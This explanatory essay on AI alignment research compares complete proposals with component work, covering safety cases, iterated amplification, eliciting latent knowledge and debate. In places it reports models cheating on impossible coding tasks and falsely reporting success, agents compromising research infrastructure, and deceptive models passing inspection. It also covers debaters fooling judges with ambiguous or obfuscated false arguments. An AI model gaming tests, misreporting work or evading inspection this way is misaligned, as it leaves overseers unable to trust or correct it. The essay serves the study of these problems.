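# When complete end-to-end alignment proposals help more than incremental component research

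## Complete proposals, component research and how to compare them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. An alignment team can write out a complete scheme for making an advanced AI system safe, from training to everyday use, and look for places where the scheme would fail. Or it can take one part of the problem, such as collecting human feedback, and improve it through experiments on today's models.

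A *complete proposal* is a design for how developers would train, check and deploy an AI system, with reasons why the result would be safe. *Component research* is work on one method or problem. Researchers judge it by experiments on current systems, and it does not have to fit into a full design. Most work falls somewhere between the two. For example, a team can write a full design but leave several parts for others to fill in, or run an experiment on one method because a larger plan depends on it.

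Supporters of complete proposals often argue that trial and error may not be enough, because a very capable system could do irreversible harm the first time a method failed. Those who favour component research can point to methods that already work in products, such as the human feedback used to train ChatGPT.

### A research agent inside a company

An AI system that does research inside an AI company is a good example, because such systems now exist. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up,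 pause or deploy a system. They also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The agents' performance also varies by task. In OpenAI's November figures, they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*).

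Suppose a company wants to give such an agent more freedom, in particular to help find out whether the company's next model is safe.

### Training by reward, and where it goes wrong

A language model first learns to continue text, which does not make it a useful assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a raw Llama 3.1 model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The output names George W. Bush, then moves on to Florida politics, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

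Developers turn such a model into an assistant in three steps. They first train it on examples of good answers. They then collect people's choices between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences by giving each answer a numerical score. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and coding, an automatic check can often replace the reward model.

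Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". If developers optimize it too hard, the score can keep rising after the answers stop improving, so they also limit how much training changes the model.

It is hard to find someone who can score a research agent's work correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), separates crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, while deciding what the experiment implies is a fuzzy one. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since anybody can tell whether a photograph shows a bus. Tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically wrong, as it was when nineteenth-century physicists accepted the luminiferous aether.

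If reviewers reliably approve a certain kind of bad argument, training on their approval teaches the agent to make such arguments. The mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Models already make cruder errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They add that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

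*Scalable oversight* means giving an AI system accurate feedback on work that people cannot easily judge themselves. Most methods use AI to help, for instance by breaking a hard question into smaller ones that a person can check.

Even a perfect reward would leave another problem. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates two questions:

- *Outer alignment* is about the objective. If the agent really did try to maximise this reward, would its developers like the agent they got?
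- *Inner alignment* is about the agent. Does training produce a system that pursues that objective, including in new situations?

A reward for reports that reviewers approve of fails on outer alignment, since a persuasive false report gets the same reward as a true one. An agent could also fail on inner alignment even with a flawless reward. It might have learned to raise benchmark scores, which went along with good research in every training task, and keep raising them when doing so no longer goes along with good research. Hubinger also asks whether a developer could train the system without losing its lead over competitors, and whether the finished system would do the work people want from advanced AI. A proposal to do nothing is quite safe in itself, but it leaves the world no better off.

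### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. UK AISI adopted the term for AI in 2024, and counted training as well as deployment among the settings a safety case can cover. The writer breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims, each with evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. For the research agent, the top claim might be that the agent will not cause serious harm while it works on this company's network with these permissions. If the company gives it new permissions, someone has to make the argument again.

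Nobody can write a full safety case for a system that does not exist. For much more advanced models, UK AISI proposed safety case sketches, which set out the argument and the evidence it would need. A sketch is one way of writing a complete proposal. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

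### What a complete scheme for the agent would need

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, gives an idea of the parts involved. The company's list runs from sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research, through alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, to safeguards for outside users and a process for responding to incidents. Add a training signal and a rule for deciding when to deploy, and a scheme for the research agent looks roughly like this:

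| Part of the scheme | What it has to do | What it needs from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training signal | Reward good research, including research that reviewers struggle to judge | An agent that tries its best in training, so that rewards act on its real abilities |
| Tests before use | Find out what the agent is trying to do | An agent that behaves the same way when it recognises a test |
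| Containment | Keep the agent inside its permissions | A correct list of which permissions are dangerous |
| Monitoring | Catch harmful actions early | Reviewers with time to read the alerts |
| Deployment decision | Approve, limit or stop the agent | Test results whose likely errors the decision-makers understand |
| Incident response | Repair the damage and retrain the agent | First failures small enough to repair |

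The right-hand column lists *interface assumptions*, which are the things one part of a design needs from another. Designers often leave them unstated, and experiments on a single part rarely test them.

Parts can also affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. The company thought researchers had probably moved some experiments to models the restrictions did not cover. Anyone who looked only at Astra would have missed the increase elsewhere.

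### What a whole design can reveal

In its 2025 alignment agenda, UK AISI made the main argument for writing out a complete proposal. Links between research areas are hard to spot, and the most useful work for one team depends on what other teams are doing. Researchers therefore drift towards problems that are attractive in theory or easy to test, and neglect others, even ones the whole system depends on. Hubinger had found an example in 2020, when most of the literature on the leading proposals concentrated on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment.

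Stating an interface assumption can also let people work in parallel. For example, UK AISI's agenda includes the problem of finding inputs that would make a model misbehave. A team working on scalable oversight can assume that someone else will solve this problem and work on its own part, while researchers who study the insides of models search for those inputs. This only works if someone does solve the problem.

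Some hidden assumptions are about people. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current oversight methods rely on a single person judging each small question clearly and correctly. Most also rely on the small answers being easy to combine, which is doubtful when the question is whether the next model is dangerous. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that it is safe. If each paper had a one-in-five chance of missing a real danger (the numbers here are invented) and the papers erred independently, the chance that all ten missed it would be 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. But if all ten relied on the same theory of how models behave, and there were a one-in-twenty chance that the theory was wrong in a way that made them all miss the danger, the chance would be about one in twenty. The overall judgement can therefore be badly overconfident even if every paper is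 sound on its own terms.

A written argument also gives outsiders something to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) covers Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The reviewers found that the top-level claim ruled out severe harm from a misaligned model in general, while the supporting argument covered only scheming. The document also did not define "severe harm" precisely and left several objections unanswered. Finding such faults of wording and logic takes fairly little effort once the argument is written down, and an experiment on the model would not have revealed them.

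### What it can cost

The detail that makes a design easy to inspect also makes it depend on guesses. UK AISI accepted that its sketches might need "significant guessing" and would apply less widely as a result. Guessing becomes *premature commitment* when a team settles on a design choice, or commits money and people to it, before there is enough evidence to choose well. For example, a company might build all its monitoring around reading the agent's written reasoning because today's models often write out their intentions there. If later models stopped doing so, the company would be left with staff, a budget and tools for a method that no longer worked.

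Premises can change quickly. Early writers on scalable oversight anticipated AI output that people could not understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of output is likely to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too hard to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. A scheme that requires a person to read everything the research agent writes would already be hard to carry out.

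Another drawback is false confidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues see a risk of this in AI, where most safety cases address only whether a finished model is ready to deploy. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of choices engineers made throughout development, and that passing the final tests is only one part of the case for their safety. They also object to splitting a safety case into pieces, such as a separate one for the first stage of training, because the stages depend on each other.

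The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases more broadly, arguing that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That seems right for a case that engineers maintain from the start of a project, but it is a weaker defence of a document written in the month before a launch.

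### Four questions for each case

Whether a complete proposal was worth the effort depends on what came of it. Four questions help to find out:

1. What did the complete design reveal? A useful answer names a particular gap, assumption or error. A general feeling that the problem has become clearer does not count for much.
2. Was it already known? UK AISI wrote that the open problems in its sketch for debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a judge, were not new, and that the sketch clarified exactly what needed solving. That is worth having, but it is less than a discovery.
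3. Did it change what people worked on? New experiments, grants or hires would be evidence. A gap that everyone acknowledges and nobody works on has not helped yet.
4. What happened when a premise failed? Sometimes the effort is lost and sometimes pieces of it survive. One reader of UK AISI's agenda did not expect debate to work out, but still thought that many of its subproblems would be useful.

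### Why a fair comparison is hard

Few complete proposals have got beyond documents and small experiments. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for making AI agents reliable, describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical and says it is premature to rank the main oversight methods for agents in real use. Some component methods, by contrast, are in daily use with real users, so people can see where they succeed and fail. Complete proposals mostly help people notice gaps, and that benefit is hard to count.

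Alignment is also hard to measure. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead use stand-ins such as honesty tests, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about alignment. A comparison based on those tests will tend to favour component research, because the tests can only measure current models.

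Nobody can observe what the same people would have produced if they had spent the same money on other work. An ordinary experiment might have exposed a flaw a year after a complete design did. Researchers also move between the two approaches and take ideas with them, so it is hard to credit either one. Anyone can check what people had written before a design appeared, what they found by working through it, and what they did afterwards. That sequence can establish that the design came before a finding, but not whether anyone needed the design to reach the finding.

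## Iterated amplification and the comparison of eleven proposals

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed *iterated amplification* as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers nobody can grade. A model learns to imitate a person assisted by several copies of the model, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. It is a good first case because researchers tested parts of it and Christiano later published detailed accounts of how it could fail.

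Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out the training procedure in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and ran it on small problems. They intended it for much larger tasks, such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. No single person can take in enough information to judge such work, and its results take years to appear.

### One question through two rounds

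One of the small problems illustrates the method. There are 64 lockers, each holding a slip with a locker number on it, and no number appears twice. The task is to find which locker you reach if you start at locker 5 and follow the slips seven times. The model can see all the slips but has not learned to follow them. The person knows how to follow them but can take only three steps on any question, and each step is either opening a locker or asking the model something.

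In the first round the model's answers are noise, so the person ignores them. With only three steps, the person can't answer the seven-slip question but can answer any question about two or three slips. The model trains on these answers until it can correctly answer where three slips from any locker lead.

In the second round, the person tries the seven-slip question again and asks the model where three slips from locker 5 lead. The model answers 40. The person asks where three slips from locker 40 lead, and the model answers 12. The person then opens locker 12 and finds the answer, 33. The model is trained to give 33 straight away, and to answer other questions about four to seven slips just as directly.

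A third round reaches 15 slips, a fourth 31 and a fifth 63. If σ(x) is the number in locker x, and σᵏ(x) is the locker that k slips lead to, the person is using two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) for an even number of slips

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))) for an odd number

In the actual procedure, the rounds overlap. A second model also learns to imitate the person's part of the work, which is choosing what questions to ask and combining the answers. This model produces most of the training examples to save the person time.

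The model never gets an answer key, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the results. This matters a lot for transit systems, though hardly at all for lockers. A person comparing two transit designs might ask the model which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Weighing the replies takes value judgements, for example about which passengers the system should serve best. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the model would learn these judgements along with the skill.

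### What has to be true for it to work

Iterated amplification requires that hard questions can be split into easier ones, though the person splitting them does not need an efficient method. If ten copies of the model working together did only 10% better than one, the model would still have something better than itself to learn from. But some problems may need an insight that nobody can divide into steps, in which case more assistants would not help. Researchers working on debate later found a related threat, which is that some false arguments have flaws nobody can feasibly locate.

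The error rate also has to stay low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model copies its teacher correctly 99% of the time, that each new question needs two answers from the round before, and that a single wrong answer makes the result wrong. Accuracy after n rounds is then 0.99 to the power 2ⁿ − 1, which is 97% after two rounds, 73% after five and almost zero after ten. A working system would have to catch mistakes during the process or make far fewer of them.

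The last requirement is that imitation carries over the person's intentions as well as their answers. If the cycle went on forever and the imitation were perfect, the model would give the same answers as an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". But real training only makes the model's answers match on the questions it has practised. The 2018 paper noted that the model might solve a task in a completely different way from the person, and counted this as an advantage because splitting a problem up is often slower than considering it whole. But this possible difference also means that developers cannot infer the model's aims from the good intentions of the people it imitated.

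### Three tests

The 2018 experiments covered five problems, including the locker puzzle and finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues compared the result with a model trained on correct answers in the ordinary way. Amplification learned all five problems with at worst a modest delay, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

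Errors did not grow out of control either. The training moved on to larger problems only after the model got at least 85% of its current answers right, and the program returned a question mark when the partial answers contradicted each other. These results show that the loop can work when a good way of splitting the problem exists. As the paper acknowledged, they give no evidence that people can find one for designing a transit system.

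Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied ways of dividing up reasoning, used people in its test again and left out the training. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert backed the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

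The test produced 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full argument, accuracy reached 69%. The test passed only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The 69% figure depends on a pass mark that Ought chose after seeing the data, and accuracy was 59% and 55% at two other settings. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

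The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Under a more lenient pass mark, nine false claims got through, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. Other claims were hard to rebut with a short quotation. One was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The review as a whole made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no single line short enough to show a judge did. Whoever splits a question has to give each piece the context it needs, which is hard to know in advance.

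A year later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried the idea on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their GPT-3 models could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised batches of summaries until only one summary was left. People wrote example summaries and chose between the model's attempts at each level without having to read the book. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per piece of training data.

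For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a seven-point scale. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but its summaries were far worse on average than the human ones.

Many of the summaries read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which was given little beyond that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Errors also accumulated from one level to the next, so the summaries of whole books scored lower than the work at any single level. More surprisingly, training on all the levels gave no better results than training on one small branch at the start of the book, and the last large model was noticeably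 worse than the one before it.

Wu and colleagues suspected that part of the trouble came from how the levels interacted. Whenever the model changed how it summarised passages, the higher levels received text unlike anything they had trained on. A team that worked only on summarising passages would not have run into this problem, so building the larger structure helped here. Some models can now take in a whole novel at once, which removes one reason for splitting books up. The other reason remains, because the person giving feedback still has not read the book.

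None of the three tests ran the whole scheme. In the 2018 test, a program replaced the person. Ought's test used no model. The book project split the text by a fixed rule and never trained a model to summarize a book directly. Each test checked one or two of the requirements under conditions that made the others easy, and none checked whether the teacher's intentions would carry over to a trained model.

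### Eleven proposals on one scale

In May 2020, between the last two of these tests, Hubinger assessed amplification and ten other designs on outer alignment, inner alignment and competitiveness. Competitiveness covers both the cost of training (training competitiveness) and the usefulness of the finished system (performance competitiveness).

Outer alignment for amplification depends on whether the large tree of people would give good answers, which depends on who those people are and how they behave. Imitating language would probably be a practical way to train a system for general decision-making, but perhaps not for fine motor control.

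Inner alignment was the weak spot because nothing in the basic loop checks what objective the trained model has learned, so Hubinger had to add a check. One variant adds *intermittent oversight*, in which a person helped by the previous version of the model inspects each new version for signs of deception. This might come too late, since a model that had already become deceptive could hide the signs. Another variant uses *relaxed adversarial training*, which makes the overseer's estimate of the risk part of the training signal, so that training discourages deception from the start. However, the model might learn only to pass the inspection.

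Most of the other designs have the same two-part structure:

| Proposal | What the model learns from | Main safeguard against bad aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Rewards in a setting that favours honesty and cooperation | Tools for looking inside the model |
| Imitative amplification, first version | Answers from a person helped by the model | Intermittent oversight |
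| Imitative amplification, second version | The same | Relaxed adversarial training |
| Approval-based amplification | Approval from a person helped by the model | Relaxed adversarial training |
| Microscope AI | Large amounts of data | People study what it has learned and never let it act |
| STEM AI | Science and engineering problems | A sandbox, and little knowledge of people |
| Narrow reward modelling | A learned reward for limited tasks | Tools for looking inside the model |
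| Recursive reward modelling | A reward that people set with help from earlier models | Relaxed adversarial training |
| Debate | Winning arguments before a judge | Tools for looking inside the model |
| Amplification with an extra reward | Imitation plus a second objective | Relaxed adversarial training |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Both methods in parallel | Relaxed adversarial training |

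Nine of the eleven proposals depend on one of three safeguards, each of which needs an overseer who can recognise a dangerous model by inspecting or testing it. The comparison shows that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all lack a way for the overseer to do this. They had looked like rival solutions, and the literature on them was mostly about their training signals. An experiment comparing two training signals could not have revealed the shared gap, because both could produce excellent answers even if the safeguard did not exist.

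One reviewer said at the time that a reader could have pieced together most of the proposals from scattered blog posts, but that no single article fully described even one. The same reviewer objected to the definition of outer alignment, which depends on what a model with a perfect score would be like. For almost any way of scoring, that model might be one that tampers with the score, so a proposal could fail to meet the definition for a reason that never matters in practice.

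Another reader asked why there were eleven proposals, since anyone can make more by combining their parts differently. Four of the training methods (imitation, approval, recursive reward modelling and debate) and three safeguards already give twelve pairs, of which the list contains five. This reader suggested describing proposals by how much they depend on factors such as human supervision, competition between AI systems, the training environment or tools for reading a network. Each proposal could then get separate judgements on how much it would help if certain assumptions held and how likely those assumptions were.

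That correction seems fair, and it partly favours component research, since a better tool for inspecting models would improve many of the combinations at once. But only the assembled list made clear how many designs needed such a tool. The framework had little visible effect on other people's work. Almost two years later, a commenter was surprised to find that only one other post had linked to it.

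### Proposing a strategy and breaking it

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that at first looked for flaws in alignment methods without running them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the clearest account of this approach, which it describes as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training a model. The breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a bad result. The builder then has to show that the situation makes no sense or propose a new strategy.

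Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera will show under each possible plan, then carries out the plan whose predicted video people like best. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a perfect video. To predict that video, the system must somehow have taken the tampering into account. The aim is to train an extra part, the reporter, to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

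The builder first suggests training the reporter on easy cases, where people know what happened. The breaker points out that this training could produce either of two reporters, because both give the right answer in every easy case. One translates the system's knowledge into human terms, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. When the video is misleading, the second reporter gives the wrong answer.

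Next, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the results truthfully. That exposes a reporter that copies an ordinary viewer. But the reporter might instead copy a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would pass the training and still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.

The builder gives people AI assistants, trained by amplification or debate, to teach them the physics. For the sake of argument, the breaker accepts that these assistants work and are honest. The system learned about the world through gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a network's numbers to fit its data. Explaining what it learned in a way people can follow might take far more computation than learning it did. In that case, developers who insisted on the explanation would fall behind those who did not.

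This objection is more fundamental than anything in the three tests, because it holds even if people split questions well and every assistant is honest. Critics had raised related cases since 2016, such as translation between two languages when each person involved knows only one. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues made the difficulty more precise and showed that it affects a whole family of methods.

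In the essay *My research methodology*, also from 2021, Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of serious failure. He argued that such stories are quick to invent, so researchers can discard weak ideas much faster than by experiment and can study problems that might appear only in very capable systems. Researchers can also catch some mistakes in the stories themselves. In one of Christiano's, an AI simulated the world atom by atom, including the computer it was running on. This is impossible, so he had to find a more modest version before the story could count against a proposal.

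A possible failure may still be very unlikely. Experiments are needed to find out whether gradient descent would produce the honest reporter or the one that imitates a viewer, and ARC's call for solutions, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, acknowledged that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". A method that discards every strategy with a conceivable flaw may discard one that would have worked on every system ever built. Worst-case analysis also leaves out ordinary problems. For example, judges can fail to notice missing evidence, and a final training run can make a model worse. Researchers learned about these problems by trying things, not from thought experiments about a superhuman AI guarding a vault.

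Christiano expected that practical work would eventually take far more effort than theory, partly because someone would have to measure whether a safe method required 1.01 or 101 times the resources of an unsafe one. He thought there was about an even chance that no great theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, and he recommended pursuing theoretical and empirical work in parallel.

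Other people did take up the problem. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the centre evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. This is better evidence of influence than Hubinger's list, although paying people to look at a problem does not show that it was the right one.

### Where the work had gone by 2026

Researchers in scalable oversight still commonly split questions into smaller ones, a part of amplification that outlived the full scheme. The organisation behind the film-review test moved on to software in which language models split the questions, for instance to examine how a medical trial used placebos. Comparing such methods by experiment remained difficult. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, listed on the website of the research training programme MATS, starts from the claim that the many proposed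 methods lack a systematic empirical framework.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself changed direction. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced that he was back as its executive director and described a search for mechanistic explanations. Such an explanation shows how a network's calculations produce its behaviour, well enough to predict what the network will do in new situations. The work begins with systems much simpler than a vault guard, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve its methods for estimating the behaviour of small networks with random settings.

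Christiano puts the chance of reaching the most ambitious goals at about 10%. He presents the project as a backup in case existing methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he thinks is 20–30% likely. He writes that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding compared with inventing new methods, and that understanding should now make up the large majority of alignment work. If the project fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months, because it depends on a specific technical claim that could turn out to be false.

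## Debate from 2018 to 2024: a flaw found by trying the whole scheme

Christiano and two colleagues at OpenAI came up with *debate* while trying to understand amplification better. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge's verdict sets their rewards. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules, a theorem about what the game could achieve, and a long list of reasons it might fail.

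### The 2018 game

Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true, useful information. The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as AI systems have done in Go. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

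Suppose someone asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

The debaters never discussed Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The full case for either place is a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large for anyone to read, and the debate followed one branch. This can be enough if both debaters are strong. Alice would have used her best objection to Bali, so if it fails, her others would probably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur can watch a single game of Go and get a fair idea of which professional is better without considering all the moves they might have made.

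For this to work, a debater who abandons an argument halfway has to lose, or the debate would keep moving from one branch to another. The scheme also depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### What a weak judge could decide

The theorem comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can decide only the problems it can solve quickly. If one AI system shows it a proposed solution, it can also decide problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters who play optimally, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can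 solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

If H is the judge's verdict on question q, with 1 meaning yes, the debate comes out as yes when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₂), she has a further statement x₃, and so on until the judge says yes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. There are eight primes up to 20, but suppose Alice claims nine. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers five up to 10 and four above. Bob knows there are only four up to 10, so he challenges that half. Alice splits it again, into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. Bob challenges the second group, and after two more challenges Alice is left claiming that 9 is prime. The judge only has to add up Alice's numbers and check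 whether 9 is prime. Each challenge halves the range, so a false count of the primes up to a billion would take only about 30 challenges.

But Bob has to know the correct count for every range Alice names. The theorem guarantees this by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

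"AI safety via debate" reported one experiment, which was much simpler than the scheme it proposed. A judge program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole picture claimed different digits and revealed three pixels each, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels in total, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these tests, the lying debater had to commit to a false digit in advance. When it could change its claim during the game, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. The debaters chose their pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations of the game, without using language or being trained to debate.

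### Playing the game with people

In 2019, language models could not argue well enough to test the scheme, so a team at OpenAI had people play all the parts. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about short physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges who did not know the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

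At first the game did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The team's method was to run debates, find out how the dishonest side was winning, change the rules and try again. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, list the faults they found and how they repaired them:

| Fault | What the dishonest debater did | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
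| Evasion | Ignored questions and steered away from weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
| Ambiguity | Chose whichever meaning suited the latest challenge | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when the statement was made |
| Misleading implication | Made true claims that together suggested something false | The debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
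| Looping | Kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Overconfidence | Claimed 99.99% certainty where 98% was right, and so won 98% of the time | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

Ambiguity was particularly hard to prevent. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement would increase when the air escaped, making the tub overflow. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when questioned about the first step, and the ice with its air when questioned about the second. Each step was defensible under one of these meanings, but neither meaning supported both steps. Questioning a saved copy of the dishonest debater forces that debater to settle on a meaning before knowing which step the opponent will attack. People can't be copied, so the team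 proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

On paper, this repair even extended the game's reach beyond PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP. That result assumed unlimited debaters too.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes found the next problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because without friction its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine, but could not say which step was mistaken. Under the rules, the judge accepted any argument in which the other debater could not show a flaw.

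An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Suppose a false claim rests on 100 plausible subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but has to name the false subclaim to win. It can only guess, so it wins 1 time in 100. The dishonest debater wins the other 99 times, and training would reward it for making more such arguments.

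Letting the honest debater win by saying "one of these must be wrong" does not help, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a true claim with 100 true subclaims. If the false argument has one flawed step out of 100, a judge who checks a step at random will miss the flaw 99% of the time and see no difference from the true argument. The judge would have to check 90 steps for a 90% chance of finding the flaw, which takes almost as long as reading the whole argument without a debate.

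Such arguments are surprisingly easy to make. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is. (In formal logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false.) The debater can keep splitting each statement in two the same way, and still only one will be false. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, and even the debater who built the argument doesn't know which one is false.

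Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A standard test shows that RSA-2048, a very large number, is not prime, but nobody knew its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. They did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on such hard searches. The physics arguments worried them more. Honest explanations of the iceberg puzzles were also long. After more than 20 written steps, most branches still had not reached anything a judge could check. An expert may also distrust an argument because of intuition built by solving many similar problems, and that intuition is hard to justify to a layperson one step at a time.

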